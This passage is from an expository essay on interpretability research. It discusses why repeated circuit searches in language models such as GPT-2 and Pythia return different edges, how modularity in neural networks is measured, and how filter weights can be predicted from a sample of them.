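When researchers repeat circuit searches in pretrained language models, the edges change from run to run. If a behaviour had only one circuit, every sound search would return it, even after changes irrelevant to the task, such as new names in the example sentences. Either the network contains several mechanisms for the same job, or the searches are returning different but equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

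### Small changes, different edges

ACDC deletes edges one at a time, visiting the attention heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that when this order was shuffled in GPT-2 small and the threshold stayed the same, the circuits for the indirect-object task (choosing Mary over John) had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. The gradient method EAP has no such ordering, but changing only the names in the sentences changed which edges it selected.

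Attribution scores also vary from one input to the next. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, separate from their enumeration of every circuit in toy networks, found high variance in gradient-based scores. A search ranks edges by their average score over a sample of inputs, so this variance can change the ranking. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.0 and 0.8, and their scores vary independently across inputs with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 inputs, the weaker edge ranks above the stronger one about 39 per cent of the time. Reducing this to below 3 per cent takes about 5,000 inputs. Edges near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave a circuit by chance.

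### Two subgraphs with 96 edges in common

The researchers behind *All Circuits Lead to Rome* went further and searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used a learned mask, as Edge Pruning does, but with a stricter test: every edge outside the subgraph carries zero, so the subgraph has to work alone. After finding one subgraph, they searched again with an extra penalty:

loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

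overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the earlier subgraph

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, the λs set the weight of each term, and σ(l_e) is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge e. The solution with the lowest loss is then one that does the task while avoiding the edges already found.

On the indirect-object task, this produced subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4 per cent of the graph. Both ranked the right name first in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges. That is 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges that appear in either subgraph, a ratio I will call the overlap. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammatical agreement and Python documentation, pairs of subgraphs scored between 91 and 100 per cent and overlapped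 by 5 to 11 per cent.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 subgraphs, and 7,382 appeared in at least one. With random starting points and no penalty, the figures were 20 and 6,560. The paper concludes that the runs do not converge on a common core, but requiring an edge to appear in every run is a strict test. An edge that the search selects 90 per cent of the time has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 shared edges were also important, since they alone still got more than 90 per cent of the sentences right.

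Three of those 11 edges form a subgraph that scored 86.7 per cent by itself. They connect the input to the first MLP block, that block to one attention head in layer 10, and that head to the output. When the search excluded all three edges, it found no subgraph that scored above 80 per cent on the full task.

It did find sparse, working subgraphs without them once the researchers split the task by the order of the names. The paper takes this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the task makes it easier. If the repeated name always comes second, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name in the sentence, and a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name was repeated. In the otherwise intact network, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.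 The three edges form a single chain, so one cut should stop its signal as completely as two. The extra damage must come through other routes that use the same edges, but the experiment does not identify those routes.

### Did the search build its own solution?

Optimising a mask can reveal wiring that solves the task when almost everything else in the network is set to zero. The intact network never enters that state, so it may produce the right name in some other way. The paper claims that its alternative subgraphs are active in normal operation, unlike backups that switch on only after damage.

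Removing either subgraph lowers accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though more than 90 per cent of the other subgraph's edges and most of the rest of the network remain. The two subgraphs are therefore not independent routes to the answer, or substitutes in the sense that heads P and Q were. The drop is not independent evidence that each subgraph matters, because the loss used in the search includes a completeness term that favours subgraphs whose removal destroys the behaviour.

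The training target also makes a large difference to how much the circuits from different runs overlap. The researchers ran Edge Pruning from different random starts with two targets. One concerned only the task's answer, and the other required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between circuits on the indirect-object task was 6 per cent with the narrow target and 34 per cent with the broad one. On the Python task, the figures were 11 and 34 per cent. The paper suggests that the broad target makes the circuits look more stable than they are. I think the opposite reading is at least as natural, because a target that only concerns the answer leaves most of the network's output unspecified, so more subgraphs can meet it, including some that work differently from the network.

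Without the penalty, two random starts gave subgraphs whose edges overlapped by 18.5 per cent, about twelve times what chance would produce, so the search does favour certain edges when the penalty doesn't push it away from them. The two penalised subgraphs overlapped by 64 per cent when measured by components instead of edges, but chance would give 54 per cent because each subgraph contains about 70 per cent of all components.

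The three-edge subgraph may be an example of a constructed solution. Its attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score in the intact model. In the subgraph, the head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If it still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, which would be enough to rank the right name first. This explanation is untested.

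The experiment shows that more than one subgraph of GPT-2 can be faithful, sparse and necessary by the usual measures. The researchers saw the same pattern in Pythia-160M, though its subgraphs were less accurate on most tasks. These results do not show that an intact network runs two mechanisms at once, and the removal results suggest that the two GPT-2 subgraphs are not an example of that.

### A counting argument

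*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a theoretical explanation, which is that superposition allows different sets of contributions to the residual stream to add up to nearly the same total. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two).

For example, a network with 20 edges has 184,756 circuits that keep exactly 10 of them. If a circuit's effect can be summarised by three numbers, each rounded to one of 50 levels, there are 125,000 possible results, so at least two circuits must have the same one. The proof adds a stronger condition under which some pair with the same rounded result also has little overlap. If the remaining difference in their scores is less than half the model's margin between its top answer and the runner-up, the answer does not change.

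This argument supports the experiments less than it first appears to. It assumes that the effects of edges add linearly, and it ignores normalisation. It shows that two circuits agree with each other but assumes that they agree with the full model. It also requires more possible circuits than boxes, and the number of boxes at least doubles with every output value that must match. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even with a single value per sentence, the guarantee therefore covers fewer than 156 sentences. The finer graph in the experiments has about 32,500 edges and would allow far more sentences, but the paper does not check the condition for it. GPT-2 may well have many equivalent circuits, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

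### Different edges that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies what differences between circuits mean for the computation. The task is to copy from a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, yielding 75 circuits.

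The circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. Two runs on the same band overlapped slightly more than runs on different bands, and in all but the smallest model the circuits for rare tokens were larger. To find out whether the band-specific edges did band-specific work, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found only for one band. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

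transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means the edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only where the search found them. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions, as a share of the full circuit's accuracy.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five |
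|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 14% |

In the largest model, the edges specific to one band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Randomly chosen edges added at most 3 points in any model. Between 87 and 93 per cent of band-specific edges appeared in only one of three runs on their own band, which suggests that the search selected most of them arbitrarily. Circuits from different runs on the same band did equally well on each other's test data.

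The common core in the last column almost disappears in larger models, again because an edge had to appear every time to be included. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the gap between this strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. The strict core also contained the familiar mechanism. In the 1.4B model, it included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, and previous-token heads were over-represented in every model. Predicting from one circuit that the others would contain these two types of head would usually have been right, but predictions about particular edges would often have failed.

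In a separate intervention that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another band. In models above 70M, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, so the later layers could use either band's representation.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. Six of ten models learned both rules and passed an ablation test showing that the rules relied on different components. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and transfer efficiency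 between the rules was about −0.06. The same tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on common tokens reached 72 per cent accuracy on rare tokens, while circuits found on rare tokens reached 92 per cent on common ones, probably because the rare-token circuits were larger and included most of the edges that common tokens needed. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all positions in the text, so it would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the shared core. Both tests used one family of models, and a task that depends more on meaning might give different results.

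The choice of test can hide all of this. The looser test described in the previous section also keeps the unselected connections of each chosen component. Under that test, the strict core of the 1.4B model scores about 97 per cent and looks complete. With only the selected edges active, the core scores about 12 per cent.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Circuits can differ between runs because the search is arbitrary, but a single circuit can also combine different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a standard search on a dataset that mixed two unrelated tasks: addition, and recalling what a box contains from a text such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on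 boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. Its high faithfulness therefore did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on other versions. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models, which gave 136 pairs. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants, allowing for sampling noise. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. Those seven pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, since a one-way result may only mean that one variant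 needs a larger circuit, as with rare and common tokens in Pythia. Some one-way failures were severe, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the eighth.

Edge overlap poorly predicted whether circuits transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all. The Pythia circuits worked on each other's inputs even though their overlaps were below 0.4. Edge overlap therefore does not settle whether two circuits carry out the same computation, and running each on the other's inputs is a more direct test.

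Rai and colleagues compute every edge's attribution score for each example, cluster examples with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster. Their method separated unrelated tasks completely and mostly separated the variants in the seven hardest pairs. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method is therefore better at suggesting where to look for a second mechanism than at showing that there is none. It also relies on the same attribution scores that vary so much between inputs.

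### What one circuit supports, and what repetition adds

Before these repeated searches, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits one at a time, using three statistical criteria. Equivalence holds if the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. Independence holds if, after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the original model's scores. Minimality holds if each edge in the circuit matters more than the edges of random paths added to it.

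| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because the sample was too small to expose a flaw. A failure is more informative. The indirect-object circuit failed the independence test, which means the rest of the network still contained information about the task. This is consistent with the evidence of backup components in GPT-2. Despite the failures, all the circuits were far from random subnetworks, so they are not arbitrary.

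A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs. Even if removing it destroys the behaviour, another search might return different edges, and some examples might use a different mechanism. Finding a different circuit for a second dataset is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model handles that dataset differently.

Repeated runs show how often a search selects each edge, which is more useful than a single yes or no. If a search selects one edge 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, a majority vote over three runs keeps the first 97 per cent of the time and the second only 3 per cent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, and five or more for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of compute, as the paper's 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. In the same paper, combining edges across runs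 raised accuracy by about five percentage points but left transfer almost unchanged. When inferring unseen parts of a network, an edge that keeps appearing is a reasonable candidate for the next circuit too, while an edge that appeared only once is not.

But if a method cannot detect a backup, every run will miss it, and the backup will seem not to exist. Repetition also cannot show why the edges vary. The network may have one computation that many sets of edges describe equally well, or several independent pathways that can each produce the behaviour. The Pythia results are evidence of interchangeable circuits, but they are consistent with either explanation. Deciding between them would require removing several of the circuits, separately and together, and checking whether the behaviour survives.

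## Measurements of modularity: can one part be understood apart from the rest?

Removing a circuit shows whether a behaviour survives without it and what else breaks. If nothing else breaks, the circuit is a module, and researchers can study or edit it without knowing much about the rest of the network. Measurements of modularity fall into three kinds, which don't always agree. Modularity of wiring means neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Modularity of function means damaging one set of components impairs one ability and spares another. Modularity of subspaces means damaging one set of directions in the activations does the same, so two abilities can be separate even if every neuron serves both.

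### Groups in the wiring

The standard score for wiring is graph modularity, which comes from the study of social and other networks:

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

Here A_ij is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j (usually the absolute value of the weight), k_i is the total strength of neuron i's connections, m is the total strength of all connections, and δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of connection strength inside groups, minus the share expected if the neurons connected at random but kept their total strengths.

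For example, suppose a network has two input neurons, a and b, and two output neurons, c and d. The connections a–c and b–d have strength 3, and a–d and b–c have strength 1. With the groups {a, c} and {b, d}, 6 of the 8 units of strength lie inside groups. We would expect half by chance, so Q = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Without the weak connections Q would be 0.5, and if all four connections were equally strong it would be zero.

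A search for the best grouping usually finds a positive Q even in a random network, so Q needs a baseline. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a related measure based on how much of each group's connection strength leaves the group. Trained networks typically divided into groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The researchers could also train multi-layer perceptrons to divide more cleanly with little loss of accuracy.

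These results show that training leaves some structure in the wiring, but they don't show what the groups do. A well-separated group might contribute a little to every task. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can also change Q without changing the network's output.

### Damage that spares other abilities

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the organisation of the brain from injuries. If damage impairs one ability and spares another, the impaired ability may simply be the harder one, which would suffer first from any damage. They therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs the first ability but not the second, and damage in another place does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, express the idea as an index:

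DDI = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the losses of accuracy on each ability when the damage targets it, and C₁ and C₂ are the collateral losses when the damage targets the other ability. If the targeted losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the collateral losses are 10 and 5, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The index is zero whenever the larger collateral loss is at least as large as the smaller targeted loss.

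In an early study, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned a mask that selected which individual weights to keep for one part of its task. They tested for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever it is needed. They found a good deal of specialisation but little reuse. For example, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers tended to learn addition twice, so finding the weights that add the first pair would not reveal which weights add the second.

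### Circuits that recur but are not specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the circuits that automatic searches find in language models behave like modules. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

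They ran the search separately on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit S then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these single-example circuits. If C_i is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

High reuse means that the model seems to use the same parts from one example to the next. To measure how specific a circuit was, Li and Subramani set its activations to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits:

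specificity gap for task A = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

A gap of zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on any other task's. They also computed necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of the intact accuracy. They took all these measurements with two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and two kinds of unit: whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or single MLP neurons.

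| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to their tasks, mainly because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Of the three heads, one mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whatever tokens matter for the task.

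Some of this sharing follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each single-example circuit has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks under EAP-IG. Any two selections of 24 blocks out of 26 have at least 22 in common, so they overlap by at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. High reuse is therefore weak evidence about how such a model solves any one task.

Removing a circuit of heads and blocks found by EAP-IG does far more harm than removing random components, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. But it also harms unrelated tasks, so this evidence does not show that the circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For every task except addition, this harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Removing the components exclusive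 to addition's circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neuron circuit harms that task much more than removing another task's circuit does, but the neurons that recur in half the examples make up only about 4 per cent of each example's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the two sets of science questions by 26 to 31 per cent. The comparison also does not correct for circuit size. In the same model, the circuit for the hard science questions has about 170 neurons, while the one for the colour questions has about 6,900.

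Learned features are meant to separate concepts that share neurons, so they might do better than neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to re-express activations as a large set of features, with few active at a time. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many units, but their average reuse was only 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neuron circuits.

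The indirect-object task suggests why units that recur across examples can be the wrong ones to explain how a model chooses its answer. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

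The search method also had a large effect, and it predicted a circuit's components better than the task did. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, and two RelP circuits for different tasks by about 0.38.

Li and Subramani's main results barely changed when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, so the results are probably not a side effect of an extreme intervention. The results may not hold for larger models or for tasks that need several steps, which they did not test. In OLMo-2-1B, which has public training checkpoints, reuse was highest early on and then declined, so consistency can also vary with the stage of training.

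### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Researchers have often taken overlap between circuits as a sign that a model solves two tasks in the same way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that 78 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also appear in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations and combined them into circuits for more complex operations. Li and Subramani argue, however, that overlap does not distinguish a shared algorithm from a part that every task needs. Their circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, although the two tasks have no obvious algorithm in common.

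The objection is stronger against overlap in MLP blocks than in attention heads. Only three heads of Llama-3.2-3B appeared in all six task circuits, so two tasks that share most of their heads have more in common than the six tasks did. Besides counting shared heads, Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the coloured-objects circuit behaved more like the indirect-object circuit, and accuracy on the coloured-objects task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Their knowledge of one circuit had helped them guess what was going wrong in the other. Mondorf and colleagues' success in combining circuits is similar evidence, because we would not expect parts that were merely necessary for every task to combine into a particular new operation.

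Csordás and colleagues' finding of little reuse need not conflict with this, because they compared individual weights. An MLP block contains millions of weights, so two tasks can use the same blocks but almost none of the same weights.

### Separate directions in shared neurons

The units in these experiments are ones that the architecture supplies, and a network need not divide along them. Suppose two signals, s₁ and s₂, reach a pair of neurons like this:

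h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ − s₂

Suppose two neurons encode two signals as h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ − s₂. Removing either neuron damages both signals, so the neurons are not modular. But the combinations (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equal s₁ and s₂, and removing one leaves the other intact. A rotation of the axes is enough to separate these signals. If instead h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₂, the signals lie along directions that are not at right angles, so separating them requires a more general linear map.

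Saha and colleagues built a hierarchy of tests on this idea. They ask whether two functions occupy separate neurons, separate subspaces after a rotation, or separate subspaces after any invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions far more than others. In each test, they divide the new coordinates into one block for each function and a residual block for everything else. Two functions that separate under one test can also separate under the more permissive ones.

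They first applied the tests to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, each with 256 neurons. One set of networks had learned 11 tasks that neuroscientists use. Two of these tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, share no computation. Each network in another set received noisy motion and colour signals together and reported one or the other depending on a cue. The table gives the dissociation index at each level. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

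| Network and pair of functions | Neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Earlier researchers had found no clear groups of specialised neurons in tanh networks, and the index of 0.00 is consistent with that. The linear map nevertheless identified two subspaces that the network used separately. In the motion and colour networks, removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, close to chance, but accuracy on colour fell only to 84 per cent. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy on colour to 56 per cent and on motion only to 85 per cent. Accuracy could fall by at most about 37 points before reaching chance, so an index of 0.28 is about three-quarters of the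 maximum.

For these networks, Saha and colleagues trained the linear map with labelled examples of both functions, so that each block contained enough information for its own task, and they kept the version whose blocks did the most selective damage when removed. A flexible map might create a separation that the network does not have, so they ran several controls. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave an index of 0.0009 in the motion and colour networks, and maps trained on shuffled labels gave 0.010. Tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with or without a delay between them, scored no more than about 0.05 even with the most favourable settings, so the method does not separate every pair of tasks.

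The training can still miss a separation, so a low index may reflect a poor search. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the general linear map should never score lower than the rotation, but for the softplus networks it scored 0.70 against the rotation's 0.73. Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so both modules partly depend on it.

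In the same networks, a standard method found single directions that tracked motion and colour well, each explaining about 77 per cent of the variance, but removing one of them changed accuracy by less than half a point. Finding a direction that tracks a variable therefore does not show that the network depends on it.

Saha and colleagues tested the subspaces in image and language models by retrieval instead of ablation. They trained a linear map to separate the content of pictures from their artistic style, or the meaning of sentences from their grammar, and checked whether an item's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the property that subspace was meant to capture. In the image model Swin-Base, a picture's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. Assigning whole neurons to the two subspaces instead gave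 a ratio of only 1.1. Linear maps had a similar advantage in the language models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ResNet image models separated style poorly.

These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated linearly, but not that the models process them separately. Nobody removed the grammar subspace to check whether the model still handled meaning. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests of this kind as a next step.

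### What makes a network modular

When a task has independent parts, many networks solve it without keeping the parts separate, because training rewards the right answer and many more solutions mix the parts than separate them. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) studied what leads networks to keep the parts separate. They trained a network with four inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute a different nonlinear function of each input. During training, they added random noise to each neuron's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α.

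When α was zero, every neuron received the same noise regardless of its activity, and the trained wiring showed no clear groups. When α was 1 or 2, more active neurons were noisier, and the connections formed four groups, one for each function. The researchers counted the groups using the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the similarities between neurons' incoming weights. It has one eigenvalue near zero for each separate group, followed by a jump to larger values.

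The difference comes from the cost of mixing signals. For α = 2, the expected extra error is roughly proportional to

Σ (outgoing weight)² × (activity of the neuron)²

A neuron that carries an irrelevant signal becomes more active and passes on more noise. If the noise is constant, the penalty is the sum of squared weights, which does not change when signals are rotated among the neurons, so mixing them adds no penalty. The network can also become modular without noise if this sum is added to the training loss. Activation functions that level off, such as tanh, weaken the effect because the neuron's response barely grows with larger inputs.

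Under this pressure, the network still mixed values where the task required it. When a task required mixing two inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate groups afterwards. When the task required mixing two results, it did so only in the last layer. However, the number of training examples needed for the groups to appear grew exponentially with the number of functions. Qian and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of functions and m the number of points needed for one. With m = 10, two functions would need about 200 examples and four about 40,000.

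Penalties that favour few connections can also promote specialisation. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five rules of binary arithmetic at once. They removed each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, then tested subnetworks made of the weights that most affected each rule. Under an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero, these subnetworks were small and still performed the rule they were selected for, but did worse on the others. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares and mainly shrinks weights, produced larger and less specialised subnetworks. Specialisation was strongest in the deepest hidden layer, while the first layer remained largely shared between rules.

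Qian and colleagues found no modular wiring in a shallow linear network trained with an L1 penalty. This does not contradict the result of Shi and colleagues, who used nonlinear networks and measured which rules each weight affected, not whether the neurons formed groups. Shi and colleagues also gave each rule its own outputs, which made specialisation easier. The few connections in a sparse network can still link all its neurons, so sparsity alone does not make the weight-sparse transformers trained at OpenAI modular.

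One reason for wanting modular networks is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Shi and colleagues tested a limited form of it. They rebuilt one of their rules, a(a + b), from the subnetworks for addition and multiplication, and also, as a² + ab, from those for squaring, multiplication and addition. With strong enough L1 penalties, both versions performed at least as well as the full network. However, they ran the subnetworks as separate programs and rounded each intermediate result to binary digits before passing it on. The test therefore shows that researchers can recombine the parts from outside, but not that the network combines them this way itself.

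Qian and colleagues report that networks given a modular structure in advance generalise well beyond their training data, because each part can learn its own function. This supports designing networks to be modular. It is weaker evidence that a modularity score measured after ordinary training predicts generalisation, since in their experiments the groups emerged only once the data covered the input space densely. Csordás and colleagues linked the lack of reuse in their networks to poor generalisation on language tasks, which is consistent with such a relationship but does not test whether a modularity score predicts generalisation.

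### When a circuit can be treated in isolation

Researchers can explain a behaviour from its circuit alone only if the rest of the network does not change what the circuit does. Editing the circuit safely requires a different kind of independence, in which other behaviours do not depend on the circuit. Li and Subramani's specificity gap measures only this second kind. A low gap does not make a circuit explanation wrong, because a component used in every task can still have a definite role in one of them.

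An explanation at the level of heads and MLP blocks can therefore hold under stated conditions. For instance, Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object task explains how the heads choose a name while the MLP blocks operate normally. There is much less support at this level for editing a whole block, or for predicting that removing the circuit would affect only one behaviour.

Neurons and learned features separate tasks better, but which ones matter changes from example to example. A circuit made of them can be treated in isolation for a single prompt, or perhaps a narrow template, but extending it to the whole task requires showing that the same units recur. The best evidence of separation in both directions is for subspaces, but it comes from small recurrent networks and pairs of tasks that share no computation. In language models, subspace tests have so far shown that information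 is separable, but not whether the computations are separate.

Showing that two abilities are independent also requires knowing what both of them are. Saha and colleagues' method needs labelled examples of each function before it can look for separate subspaces, and a specificity gap covers only the tasks in the comparison. A researcher who has studied one circuit can't use either method to show that it is independent of abilities nobody has thought to test. Even if the circuit is a module, that doesn't show what the other modules contain.

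## Measurements of regularity: predicting weights and wiring from other weights and wiring

Predicting what an unexamined part of a network contains requires its structure to correlate with that of the examined parts, and only measurement can show whether training produces such correlations. Most of the measurements come from image models. Some researchers have predicted the rest of a neuron's weights from a sample of them, and others have found neurons that are transformed copies of one another.

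### Filling in a filter from a few of its weights

A neuron in the first layer of an image network has a weight for each pixel it reads. In networks trained on photographs, these weights usually form a smooth pattern, such as a soft-edged stripe, so the weight at one pixel tends to be close to the weights around it. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, turned this into a prediction rule. They keep the weights at a random set of positions, α, and compute the whole filter from them:

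w = k_αᵀ (K_α + λI)⁻¹ w_α

Here w_α holds the kept weights, K_α holds the similarity between each pair of kept positions, k_α holds the similarity between each kept position and every position in the filter, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. For pixels, similarity falls with distance:

k(i, j) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly it falls. Take three pixels in a row, with σ equal to one pixel and λ = 0, and suppose the outer two have weights 0.8 and 0.6. The middle pixel's similarity to each neighbour is 0.61, and the neighbours' similarity to each other is 0.14. The predicted middle weight is 0.61 × (0.8 + 0.6) / 1.14 = 0.75. If the true weight were −0.5, the formula would still give 0.75, because it assumes smoothness and has no way to check it. Far from any kept position, the prediction falls to zero.

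This is a form of the low-rank assumption. The general formula for completing a low-rank matrix requires the complete weights of some neurons to determine how the missing positions depend on the kept ones. The kernel specifies that dependence in advance, so a few weights per neuron are enough.

### Networks trained to be predictable

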